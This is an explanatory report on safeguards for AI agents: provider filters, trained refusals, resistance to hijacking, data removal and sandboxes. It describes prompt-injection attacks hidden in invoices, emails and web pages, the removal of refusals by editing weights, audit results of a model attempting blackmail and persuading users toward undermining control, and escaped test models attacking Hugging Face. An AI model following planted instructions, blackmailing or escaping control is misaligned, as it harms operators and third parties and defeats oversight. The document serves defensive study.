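The router handles all 350 requests and so could look for the pattern across them, but by default OpenRouter doesn't store the text of requests or answers. It keeps information about each request, such as its length and response time. It also samples a small number of prompts, without linking them to an account, to measure what people use models for. These records could show that an account is unusually busy, but not that it is being used to write invoices.

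OpenRouter announced that from 27 October 2026 it would scan every request to detect child sexual abuse material, including requests from customers who had chosen zero retention, and might keep flagged content for human review. A router can therefore filter everything it passes on, but OpenRouter has so far announced such screening only for this category.

Customers can also choose a host by how much it records. OpenRouter publishes each host's retention policy and lets customers exclude any host. An honest owner may use this setting to protect the firm's mail, but a fraudster can use it to avoid hosts that keep evidence.

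Hosts also find it harder to tell users apart when requests come through OpenRouter. When a host requires a user identity, OpenRouter sends a scrambled one instead of the customer's name. An app maker can add an identifier for each of its own users. If it doesn't, they all look like one person to the host, and a block that one user triggers can affect the whole account. The identifiers are also reliable only if the app maker supplies them honestly.

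### The April 2026 subscription change

Whether a blocked user can find an equivalent elsewhere depends on what the agent does. A decision by Anthropic that was unrelated to safety offers some evidence. From 4 April 2026, people could no longer use a flat-fee monthly Claude subscription to run OpenClaw, and Anthropic planned to extend the rule to other third-party agent software.

Anthropic cut Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw because of limited capacity. Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code, said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed*. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) gave an estimate of more than 135,000 running copies of OpenClaw. It also said that one agent working all day could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of computing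 at API prices, while a top subscription cost $200 a month.

Under Anthropic's April rule, operators could still use Claude in OpenClaw by paying for each request through the API or buying extra usage on top of a subscription. In May, Anthropic announced a monthly credit that subscribers could spend on outside agents. VentureBeat (2026) called this a major reversal with a catch, because the credit was small and expired each month. Anthropic paused the credit plan on 15 June. Its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* states that outside apps still draw on subscription limits, so the April rule did not last in its announced form.

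In the meantime, some operators had switched models. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw* describes how an analyst redirected an OpenClaw agent's requests from Claude to the open-weight Kimi K2.5 through OpenRouter, which cut the cost by a factor of about 20. The analyst kept a Claude subscription for serious programming but reasoned that a lightweight assistant did not need Anthropic's better models. Axios found other users looking into models they could run at home.

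Usage figures are consistent with this account but do not prove it. Z.AI's GLM 5 Turbo, with 885 billion tokens in a month, and MiniMax M2.7, with 859 billion, led OpenRouter's OpenClaw ranking in a copy from about early May. But Gülen reported the 61% share of Chinese models on OpenRouter in February, before the change, so these models' low prices may explain their lead even without the change.

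Many customers also kept paying for Claude. CodeSOTA's *Which models do AI agents actually use?* analysed OpenRouter data for 30 apps over a month ending around mid-April. A cheap model from Xiaomi processed the most tokens, but customers spent the most on Claude Opus 4.6, $25.1 million of the $74.6 million total. Those customers presumably do not regard the cheap models as equivalent.

The episode suggests that operators can easily replace the model behind a simple assistant, but that it is harder to replace the one behind difficult programming work. Writing false invoices is simple work, and a banned fraudster has a stronger reason to switch than a subscriber facing a higher bill, who could have stayed and paid. A ban from the best closed models would hinder an attacker more if the attacker needed their full ability, for example to find new software flaws.

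### The same weights with and without a filter

Because anyone can host an open-weight model, researchers can try to measure what a provider's filter adds. Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3, from August 2026, compared the model on Moonshot's service with the same weights at Together. The differences were large:

| Test result | Moonshot: filter on, reasoning on | Together: no filter, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
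| Attempted blackmail in a test scenario | 4% | 22% or 26%, depending on the grader |
| Honesty score under pressure (higher is better) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Tried to persuade a user on topics about undermining control | 7% | 95% |
| Refused harmless requests | 70% | 4% |
| Refused harmful requests | 98% | 86.5% |

The improvement in the first three rows can't be credited to Moonshot's filter alone, because the model also reasoned before answering on Moonshot's service and did not at Together. A model that reasons first may decide against blackmail without any filter. Separating the two causes would require at least one more set of runs, such as the model at Together with reasoning on. Agarwal acknowledges that both the filter and the reasoning could lower the rate of bad behaviour, and treats the Moonshot figures as a lower bound.

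The clearest sign of the filter's effect, as distinct from the model's, is the large number of blank answers. Moonshot's service returned blank answers to 93.1% of the questions in a biology test and to most of the harmless requests in a test of excessive refusal. Refusals written by a model usually include an explanation, so blank answers point to a filter. They could also distort the other results, for example by lowering the measured rate of blackmail.

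If the filter caused the whole difference in the last two rows, it stopped about 12 more of every 100 harmful requests and about 66 more of every 100 harmless ones, which is a poor tradeoff for most customers. However, the test's harmless requests were designed to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary mail would trigger the filter far less often. The figures are also uncertain because the audit's appendix gives refusal figures that do not match its main text.

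The results are weak evidence of how K3 would behave in OpenClaw, because Agarwal tested single exchanges without tools and the model's output often stated that it was in a test. It did so in all 100 episodes that Agarwal checked by hand. However, the audit shows that "Kimi K3" can behave very differently at two addresses. An owner who changes host to save money should test the agent again, even though the model's name stays the same.

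### What filters cost defenders

Hugging Face ran into a drawback of provider-side safeguards in July 2026, when it was one of the outside targets that OpenAI's escaped test models attacked. At the time it knew only that an autonomous agent had broken in. Its security team had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted to use AI agents to work out what the intruder had done, which passwords and keys it had accessed, and which actions were decoys.

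Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's team first tried to analyze the attack log with leading models through commercial APIs. This required sending large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own machines. It finished in hours what it says would usually take days, without sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

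A later report from Hugging Face identified the models that declined as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face wrote there that the models had "refused a large part of that work". This wording does not make clear how much the refusals came from a filter on Anthropic's service and how much from training in the models' weights. The filter would certainly disappear if someone else served the models, but the effects of training might remain.

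Hosts recognise the same difficulty. AWS has written that safety mechanisms can't distinguish malicious intent from legitimate need, such as that of police analysts who review threats or health workers who process notes on crises. In *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, attributes the problem to the limits of what the provider could check. It proposes that a customer send verifiable proof of who it is and where its data comes from, so that the provider can grant a narrow exception.

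Some providers make exceptions for customers they have approved. OpenAI's *Safety checks* points life scientists to a programme that offers less restricted access. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for security work, and Google Cloud logs all traffic from customers who use certain Claude models through that program. To run these programmes, a provider must know who a customer is and what the work is for, which is much harder than telling two accounts apart. Joining also takes time, which is a problem for a company in the middle of a break-in.

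In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Ng (2026) took the case as evidence that open models make cyber defence easier, an argument in the wider dispute over releasing weights. Hugging Face concluded more narrowly that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and vetting a capable model that they can run themselves. Defenders who choose a model the size of GLM-5.2 also need to have the hardware ready, which is realistic for Hugging Face but much less so for a small business such as a joinery.

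## Safeguards trained into the model

When Hugging Face moved its investigation to GLM-5.2 on its own machines, it was no longer subject to the commercial providers' filters, but it kept whatever safeguards Z.AI had trained into the weights. The two trained safeguards that matter most for agents are refusing harmful requests and resisting hijacking. They protect different people but are easy to confuse, because in both cases a well-trained model declines to do something.

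### Refusal and resistance to hijacking

A model can refuse a request from its operator. If a fraudster tells the agent to write invoices in the names of real suppliers, a refusal protects the firms that would have received them. The fraudster gains nothing from this safeguard and will remove it if possible, so it constrains only operators who leave it in place.

A model that resists hijacking keeps to its operator's task when a stranger's text contains other instructions. If a joinery uses an agent to pay invoices and one contains hidden instructions to pay a different account, this resistance protects the joinery's owner, so the owner has no reason to remove it.

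A model can be good at refusing harmful requests and poor at ignoring instructions hidden in the text it reads, or the reverse. Text hidden in an invoice may ask only for an ordinary payment to a new account, which a model trained to refuse harmful requests would have no reason to refuse. The model has to notice that the instruction came from the invoice and not from the owner. Conversely, a model that ignored every instruction in every email could still write false invoices for an owner who asked for them.

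### A government test of GLM-5.2

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports tests of both properties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published it about three weeks after Z.AI released the model in June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers without adding a filter, as an operator who hosts the model might do. The results therefore describe the model itself, and CAISI warns that results through Z.AI's API could differ.

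To test how often GLM-5.2 refuses to help with cyberattacks, CAISI wrote 30 requests for tasks such as developing an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) or evading common defences. Much security work has legitimate uses, so each request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and used the most effective one, but the model still refused most requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

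By contrast, GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI tested it as an agent on 10 tasks from ExploitBench. The test is based on real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In each task, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful exploit it can.

CAISI concludes that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with cyberattacks when the request is not framed as openly malicious. An attacker can sometimes get help by leaving out the purpose. But this gap is useful to defenders, who build exploits to check whether a flaw is serious. A model that refused all such work would have been less useful to Hugging Face in July.

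On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the US models. Some of the difference from the US models may come from filters rather than from training, because CAISI tested Claude and GPT models with their providers' filters on, as customers would use them, and tested the open-weight models without filters.

To test for hijacking, CAISI had the model work in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. It hid attacks in all three channels, with four malicious tasks for the agent to carry out. For each model, task and channel, it picked the strongest of 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios and then measured it on another. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

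CAISI also used an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the US closed models. This test covered only one malicious task and one channel in five runs, so it gives a rough ranking at best.

The tailored attacks are nonetheless a better guide to what a determined thief could do. A thief who learns that the joinery uses GLM-5.2 can download the same model and test an invoice on it as often as needed, without any provider seeing the failed attempts. With a closed model, the thief has to test through a provider's service and may lose the account.

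CAISI did not test copies of GLM-5.2 with their safeguards removed. It calls its refusal results a lower bound, because they measure how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts alone. Z.AI has since produced a successor, GLM-5.3, and delayed publishing its weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

### Six models in the same agent

An operator choosing a backend model also needs to know how models compare in the same agent software. In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) ran 47 attack scenarios in OpenClaw with six backend models. They tested each scenario first with unmodified OpenClaw and then with their own approval layer, which checks each tool call before OpenClaw carries it out.

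The layer has four parts. The first is a list of harmless commands, which lets routine work through quickly. The second checks for disguised commands, and the third compares the call with 35 patterns typical of attacks, such as reading a private key or uploading a file. The fourth blocks risky tools outside a sandbox. The layer then assigns the call a risk level. Under the strict policy that Shan and colleagues used, a call of medium risk or higher needs a person's approval, and the layer blocks it if nobody answers in time.

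| Backend model | Weights | Blocked without the layer | Blocked with the layer | Stopped by the layer, of those the model let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 83.0% | 91.5% | 4 of 8 |
| Qwen3 Max | Closed | 68.1% | 72.3% | 2 of 15 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Closed | 48.9% | 65.9% | 8 of 24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 27.7% | 31.9% | 2 of 34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 23.4% | 25.5% | 1 of 36 |
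| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 17.0% | 19.1% | 1 of 39 |

The two open-weight models did badly, but so did Gemini, which is closed. The study tested six models from six developers, so it can't separate the effect of publishing weights from the effect of how much effort each developer put into safety training for agents.

The layer helped the weakest models least, even though they left the most attacks for it to stop. Of the 39 attacks that DeepSeek V3.2 let through, the layer stopped one.

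Part of the reason is that the layer detects only what its patterns describe. Three scenarios encode a command so that it looks like random characters. DeepSeek carried out all three, with and without the layer, whereas Claude and Qwen could sometimes decode the text and identify its purpose. Other scenarios split an attack into harmless-looking steps, and the layer checks each step separately. The layer therefore depends on the model to catch attacks that take some understanding to detect, and it usually misses them when the model does.

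This can't be the whole explanation. The layer stopped eight attacks that GPT 5.3 Codex had let through. If it treated both models alike, at least seven of those attacks would have to be among the eight scenarios that DeepSeek blocked without help, which would be a remarkable coincidence. More likely, the models wrote different commands for the same task, some of which matched a pattern, or behaved differently from one run to the next. Shan and colleagues saw GPT's behavior vary between runs in at least one scenario. The differences in how much the models gained from the layer are therefore less reliable than the large differences in what they blocked without it.

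Shan and colleagues also did not measure how people use the approval prompts, and they leave tests with real people to future work. Their figures therefore do not show how often a tired owner would approve a dangerous command.

Almost all of the 47 scenarios give the agent the suspect instruction directly, for example to delete log files or read a system file, so the percentages mainly measure how often the agent refuses. A low score is not always a fault, because an honest owner might give some of these instructions, such as to check the computer's network settings.

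Only one scenario tests an instruction planted in material the agent reads. The user asks for a summary of a file that contains an instruction to collect passwords and other settings from the computer and upload them. Claude and Qwen refused in both runs, and GPT's behaviour varied. Kimi, Gemini and DeepSeek carried out the instruction in both. This result matters most to the joinery's owner, but one scenario is not enough evidence for choosing a model.

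### A larger test of hijacking

*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested only hijacking, with 120 cases in five professional settings, including finance and law. Each case plants the attack in a skill file, an email from a trusted sender or a web page. The agent does more than 40 turns of ordinary work before it encounters the attack. Wei and colleagues ran each case three times and used the majority result. An attack counted as successful only if the agent fully completed the harmful action.

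The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded in OpenClaw, so here a lower figure is better.

| Backend model | Weights | Skill file | Email | Web page | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 72.5% | 55.0% | 37.5% | 55.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 77.5% | 60.0% | 45.0% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Open | 82.5% | 67.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
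| GPT-5.1 | Closed | 90.0% | 75.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% |

Closed models came both first and last. As in the study by Shan and colleagues, a Claude model did best and Kimi K2.5 did better than a DeepSeek model, though most of the model versions differ between the two studies. GPT did much worse here than in that study, probably because this test measures something different. A model can refuse many dangerous commands from its user and still act on whatever it reads.

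Even the best model failed in 40% of cases in Wei and colleagues' test, while no public attack hijacked GLM-5.2 in CAISI's. Differences between the attacks probably explain most of this gap. CAISI used ready-made texts from the internet in its first test, whereas Wei and colleagues rewrote theirs repeatedly until they looked like normal office material and worked against leading models. They did not test GLM-5.2, and it may not have resisted all of their attacks.

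Success rates also varied with the kind of harm. Attacks that changed a setting or replaced a destination, as in changing the account number on an invoice, succeeded 30% to 35% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 55% to 70% of the time against the others. Sonnet never forwarded passwords or carried out a destructive action, while GPT-5.1 did both in at least 60% of cases.

Wei and colleagues also compared three web pages that looked the same but were worded differently. Sonnet checked other sources when the page gave an order, but accepted false information that the page stated as fact. The comparison is small, but it closely fits the joinery's problem. An invoice that states "our new account number is" contains no order, and honest suppliers send such notices when they change banks. Training can make a model more suspicious of these notices, but the email alone may not contain enough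 information to tell a true one from a false one.

The harness also had an effect. With Sonnet as the backend model, attacks succeeded in 40.0% of cases in OpenClaw, 45.8% in NVIDIA's NemoClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot, a lighter program. The last two percentages do not fit 40 cases per channel, so they were probably calculated from fewer cases, and the gap may be partly due to which cases were included.

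### How refusals disappear

All these tests used models as their developers released them, with their refusals intact. Russinovich (2026) reports in *Fool's Gold* that editing a model's weights directly can remove its refusals in minutes on consumer hardware, and that altered versions of nearly every popular model appear within days of its release. Casper and colleagues note that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards.

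The fraudster therefore does not have to persuade a model or look for a jailbreak, because downloading an altered copy is enough.

Refusals still have some value. A cooperative operator may share an agent with other people, and if an employee at the joinery asks it to forge a supplier's letter, an unaltered model may decline. Customers of a host that serves the original weights also can't change those weights to remove refusals. Someone acting on impulse may give up at the first refusal.

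Honest owners sometimes choose altered copies too, usually because they are tired of models refusing harmless requests. The makers of such copies often put "uncensored" or "abliterated" in the name. It is unclear whether these copies resist hijacking as well as the originals do. Refusing harmful requests and resisting hijacking may be largely separate abilities inside the model, but CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 apply only to the original, so an owner who installs an altered copy should assume that its resistance is untested.

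### Erosion through training for tool use

Refusals can also weaken without anyone intending it. Agents need models that use tools well, so developers and makers of derived models often add training in tool use. Yang, Padarha and colleagues studied how such training affects safety in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (October 2025).

Researchers took three Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion, all of which already refused harmful requests, and used reinforcement learning to train them to answer factual questions with a search engine. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Here the reward was mostly for correct answers, and the questions were ordinary general knowledge.

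Yang and colleagues then gave the models harmful requests from four existing collections, on subjects such as cybercrime and fake news. Another AI model scored the replies, and its scores agreed closely with those of human raters. At first, the training did not seem to have weakened the models' refusals. The Qwen model they report on scored about 92 out of 100 for refusal both before and after training, and the Llama model scored about 96 or 97. When asked how to launder money, for example, the trained Qwen model declined and searched for the legal consequences instead.

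The difference appeared when a short prompt made the models search before they could refuse. The original Qwen model still made a safe search and stopped, while the trained one made three harmful searches in a row, each about a different step of money laundering. The prompt also weakened the original models, but the trained ones did much worse, with the safety of their searches up to 68.6% lower for Qwen and 69.6% lower for Llama.

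Yang and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the two kinds of training. A search that closely matches the question is more likely to find the answer, so it is more likely to be rewarded. But the earlier safety training had taught the models to search for something else when the question was harmful.

A normal test of refusals would have missed the change, which should worry anyone who makes or chooses a derived model. A model can refuse in conversation and behave differently when its response starts with a tool call. Agent software might cause this by accident, for example through a standing instruction to search before answering, although Yang and colleagues did not test any such program. A useful safety test of a derived model therefore has to include the tools it will use.

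A model's maker can avoid this damage. Yang and colleagues added a penalty during training whenever the model's internal activity shifted towards a pattern they had linked to harmful searches. This restored the original level of safety within 200 training steps, without making answers less accurate, and needed only 0.3% more computation. The models were fairly small and had only one tool, so larger agents with access to mail and files may need more than this penalty. It also only helps with accidental damage, since someone who wants a model without refusals would leave it out.

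### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Refusals are fragile because the withheld knowledge stays in the model. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning that knowledge. An uncooperative operator then has to find the missing material and teach it to the model, which takes more work than removing a refusal.

In October 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and from the practice tasks used in its reinforcement learning, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would extend what open-weight models can do in cyberattacks.

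To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's own test, in which models exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
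| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint British and American assessment, had examined K3's hacking ability before K3's weights were released. Without the cuts, the newer model would have scored 57.2 points higher than K3. The cuts reduced that lead by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

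General programming skill probably explains much of what remains. Moonshot wanted to keep this skill, and the released model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. Someone who understands a program well enough to repair it also understands much of what is needed to attack it. Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking and defensive security as a pair for which it is still unclear whether removing data can work.

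The cuts also do little to stop an attacker who can choose between models, because DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, also open-weight, scored higher than the released K3.1 Pro. Moonshot did achieve its narrower aim, because its release did not raise the best score among open models in its own comparison. An attacker with the weights would try to restore the lost ability through further training, and neither report describes a test of whether that would work.

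Removing data has worked better for more self-contained knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which it greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology, and the models resisted attempts to reteach it. But one attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss had little effect, and removing data did not work well for simple tendencies such as rudeness or for narrow scientific topics. Filtering is also imprecise. One method used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, but it threw out many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones.

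Data removal has two further limits for agents. An agent with a web browser can look up some of what its model never learned, so data removal protects best against misuse that requires deep understanding rather than a few facts. Many harms also need no special knowledge. The fraudster's false invoices look like real ones, and a developer could not remove real invoices from the training data without making the model useless to the joinery.

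### Training against tampering

Developers can also leave the knowledge in the model and try to make its safeguards harder to remove. In tamper-resistant training, they simulate an attacker's changes to the model and train it to stay safe, or become useless, after such changes.

So far these methods have not held up well. Later attacks broke two of the methods Russinovich reviews, TAR and SEAM, without damaging the models' abilities. A third, ART, failed to stop 49% to 68% of attempts in its developers' own evaluation. A method can look strong against the attacks its makers had in mind but fail against a slightly different one, which an attacker has unlimited time to find. Casper and colleagues expect that such training will at best make harmful changes laborious. That could still deter someone with little skill or money, unless a more capable person has already published an altered copy.

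Russinovich, of Microsoft, proposes a defence that takes effect after someone removes a model's refusals. The developer trains the model to behave normally as released, but to give convincing answers that contain a serious mistake once the refusals are gone. The attacker can't tell which answers are wrong. Russinovich tested the defence on eight models with questions about chemical and biological weapons, and on seven of them, it met the criteria he had set in advance. In those seven, 51% to 90% of the answers contained a mistake that would have made the procedure fail, which was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in models without the defence whose refusals had also been removed.

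The method has several weak points, which Russinovich describes:

- Someone can ask the same question many times and combine the answers. With 64 attempts per question, this produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of questions on one Qwen model, and considerably more often on some others.
- It does nothing against jailbreaks of the unaltered model.
- It fails if an undefended version of the same model is already public, so it can only protect new releases.

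It also depends on answers being hard to check. A chemical procedure can take weeks to try out, but an agent that writes attack software can run the program to see whether it works, and a fraudster can check an invoice by reading it.

### Knowledge in removable modules

Removing data leaves a developer with a hard choice, because the same knowledge may be valuable to a hospital and dangerous in a public download. Training a separate model for each group of customers would solve this but would be very expensive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe a way to get several such models from one training run. Most of them work at AE Studio, a software and research company, and two are at Anthropic.

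Their method, GRAM, collects each kind of dangerous knowledge in its own small part of the model. Every layer of a language model contains a large block of artificial neurons. GRAM adds a few much smaller blocks next to it, called modules, one for each sensitive subject. With four subjects, the output of the combined block for an input *x* is

core(*x*) + *m*₁ · module₁(*x*) + *m*₂ · module₂(*x*) + *m*₃ · module₃(*x*) + *m*₄ · module₄(*x*),

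where each *m* is 1 if that module is switched on and 0 if it is off.

Labels on the training data determine which parts of the model learn from each text. On a virology text, the core and the virology module predict the next word together. The module always learns from the result, but the core learns only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment), so most of the specialised knowledge ends up in the module. On a general text, the core learns, and training occasionally switches on a random module so that the core works with or without it. After training, the developer can remove most of the model's specialised knowledge of a topic by deleting the module for that topic.

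To measure how much ability is left on a subject, Roland and colleagues compare each model with an ordinary one trained on all the data. A score of 0.6 means that the model predicts texts on the subject as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. The score never gets close to zero, because general knowledge of language helps with any text. The fair comparison is therefore with a model that was never trained on the subject.

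The first test used two million children's stories on 48 topics and a model with 26 million parameters. After Roland and colleagues deleted the module for stories about deadlines, the model scored 0.61 on those stories, compared with 0.65 for a model trained without them. On the general stories, it scored 0.94, while models trained on filtered data scored 0.96. Deleting the module was therefore about as effective as leaving the stories out of training, and did little damage to performance on the general stories.

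They then trained a model with 800 million parameters on web pages, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The results were again close to those of separate models trained on filtered data, with a fifth of the training compute. To imitate an attacker, they trained the models further on about half a million tokens of the missing subject. GRAM resisted this retraining about as well as data removal did. An older method, designed to make a finished model forget a subject, lost most of its effect.

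GRAM did better than data filtering when half the training texts had no label. The score on subjects meant to be missing from the model was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, where lower is better. A filter lets every unlabelled text through to the whole model. With GRAM, a module that already specialises in virology seems to absorb most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology texts. This could matter in practice because nobody can label trillions of words without mistakes.

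A developer could delete the dangerous modules before releasing the weights and reserve the complete model for customers it has checked. The fraudster's usual methods would then fail, because the released model would have no hidden knowledge to uncover. But half a million tokens is little data, and Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with much more data or computing power to recover some of the ability, even from a filtered model.

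The largest model Roland and colleagues tested had 5 billion parameters, and they trained it only once. Kimi K3 is 560 times as large. The trend up to 5 billion parameters was encouraging, since the gap between the ordinary model and the one without the module widened as models grew. But they point out in their summary that the larger models still became better, in absolute terms, at the subjects they were supposed to lack.

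They also tested only how well the models predict text, not whether the models could help with an attack. They did not give the models the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or an agent. Yang and colleagues showed that this kind of training can undo earlier safety work without anyone noticing, so it may also affect the separation between the core and the modules. Some abilities may be too closely connected to separate, and Moonshot's experience suggests that hacking and programming could be an example.

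In July 2026, Anthropic called this research a promising way to make open-weight models safer, and said in the same statement that applying guardrails to these models is very difficult. Anthropic has not used the method in its own commercial models, and the companies that publish weights, such as Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek, would have to adopt it. A developer that adopts it has to rebuild part of its training process and publish a model that is worse at some tasks, while its competitors may keep offering those abilities for free.

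## Sandboxes around the agent

An operator who changes the backend model loses the old model's training in refusing requests and ignoring strangers, but keeps the sandbox. The sandbox restricts the agent software and any program it starts by checking operations such as opening a file or connecting to an address. The check doesn't depend on how the model justified the operation or who trained the model. If the rules block access to the joinery's payroll folder, the agent can't open it, whether the request came from Kimi K3, a copy of Qwen without refusals or a bug in OpenClaw.

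An operator can sandbox an agent without help from a model provider. For example, NVIDIA's *Isolate AI coding agents like Pi with kernel-level policies* is a guide to running a sandboxed coding agent with a model on the operator's own hardware. But the operator can switch the sandbox off, so it mainly helps operators who are willing to use it.

### From the process to the network

Sandboxes usually combine several layers. NVIDIA's open-source sandbox software, OpenShell, has all the common ones. NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside OpenShell with ready-made rules. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes how the layers worked in November 2026.

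*Processes and system calls.* A process is a running program. The operating system keeps each process's memory separate. A process must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel (the core of the operating system), to do anything beyond that memory, such as reading a file or starting another program. OpenShell runs the agent under an account without administrator rights and adds a filter that blocks risky system calls, such as those for reading another process's memory. Programs the agent starts inherit the filter.

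OpenShell restricts the agent's file access with Landlock, a Linux feature that makes the kernel enforce access rules for a list of folders. The agent can read some of these folders, can read and write others, and cannot access files anywhere else. By default, it can write only to its working folder and a folder for temporary files.

*Containers.* A container gives a group of processes its own view of the computer, with its own files, process list and network connections. It still shares the host computer's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can expose the whole machine.

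*Virtual machines.* A virtual machine imitates a complete computer with its own kernel, which gives stronger separation than a container but uses more memory. OpenShell can run the agent in either one.

On an ordinary office computer, OpenShell's containers have no network of their own, and its virtual machines have no network card. The only way out is a channel to a separate program, the supervisor, which makes connections on the agent's behalf if the rules permit them. The list of permitted addresses starts empty. Each entry names an address, a port and the programs that may use it. The supervisor also refuses a connection if one of those programs has changed since it first ran.

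OpenShell sets up the outer boundary, then the file rules, then the last system-call filters, and then starts the agent. The operator has to recreate the sandbox to change the file or process rules, but can change the network rules while the agent is running.

### One attempted upload

Suppose the joinery's owner runs NemoClaw with a small Qwen model on the office computer. An email from a stranger contains hidden instructions for the agent to upload the firm's customer list to a file-sharing site. The model follows them and outputs a request to run an upload program, which OpenClaw starts.

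The process rules let the program run, because an upload needs no administrator rights and no unusual system calls.

The program can't read the list if it is among the owner's own documents, which are outside the agent's folders, but it can if the owner has copied the list into the working folder so that the agent can look up addresses.

The program then tries to connect to the site. The request goes to the supervisor, which looks for an entry that matches the address, the port and the program. It finds none, so it blocks the connection and logs the attempt. According to NVIDIA's *Network Policies*, the owner then sees all three details on a terminal screen and can approve or refuse the connection. If the owner refuses, the list stays in the office. If the owner approves, perhaps because the site's name looks familiar, OpenShell adds the site to the rules and doesn't prompt the owner again.

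The upload would also succeed if the site were already on the list, for instance because a customer shares drawings through it. The supervisor can inspect individual web requests, so the owner could let the agent download from the site but not upload to it. However, the owner has to write these rules, and OpenShell starts in "audit" mode, which logs forbidden requests but still forwards them. The theft would therefore still succeed until the owner switches to "enforce" mode, which NVIDIA recommends doing once the logs show that the rules fit the agent's work.

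The gate also would not stop the agent from emailing the list, because an agent that answers mail has to reach the mail server. Data could leave through any permitted address, including that of a remote backend model.

NemoClaw offers four sets of network rules, called tiers, on top of a short basic list:

| Tier | What it adds | Upload to an unlisted site |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Nothing by default | Blocked unless the owner approves |
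| Balanced (the default) | Sites for software packages and models, and web search | Blocked unless the owner approves |
| Open | Messaging services, Outlook and other common services as well | Blocked unless the owner approves |
| Personal | Almost any address, on the two ports that websites use | Goes through without a question |

The "Personal" tier would be a poor choice for the joinery, though its name might appeal to the owner of a small firm. NVIDIA advises using it only with trusted prompts and data, and the agent reads mail from strangers, which is untrusted. The tier also covers private addresses, so the agent could connect to other machines on the office network.

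### Three conditions

A sandbox protects the operator only if it checks every effect of the agent, the agent cannot reach the checker, and the rules are correct.

Checks on tool calls often miss what the calls end up doing. The approval layer that Shan and colleagues built, for example, examined each command before OpenClaw ran it. But if an agent writes a script and runs it later, the later tool call may contain only the script's name. The kernel still handles every file that the script opens, so rules enforced in the kernel apply to it. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that enforces rules this way. In the paper's test of whether agents follow rules, the system resolved at least twice as many violations as the alternatives, which included a prompt filter and a pattern check on tool calls. It slowed agents' work by 1.9%. One of the alternatives also worked in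 the kernel but gave no explanations, so part of the gain came from explaining to the agent what it had done wrong.

The checker's location matters because an agent that can change its own checker has no effective limits. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes the May 2026 design, in which the supervisor ran inside each sandbox and started the agent as a restricted process. By November the supervisor ran outside the sandbox, for example in its own container, so an agent that took control of everything in its sandbox would still not control the network rules.

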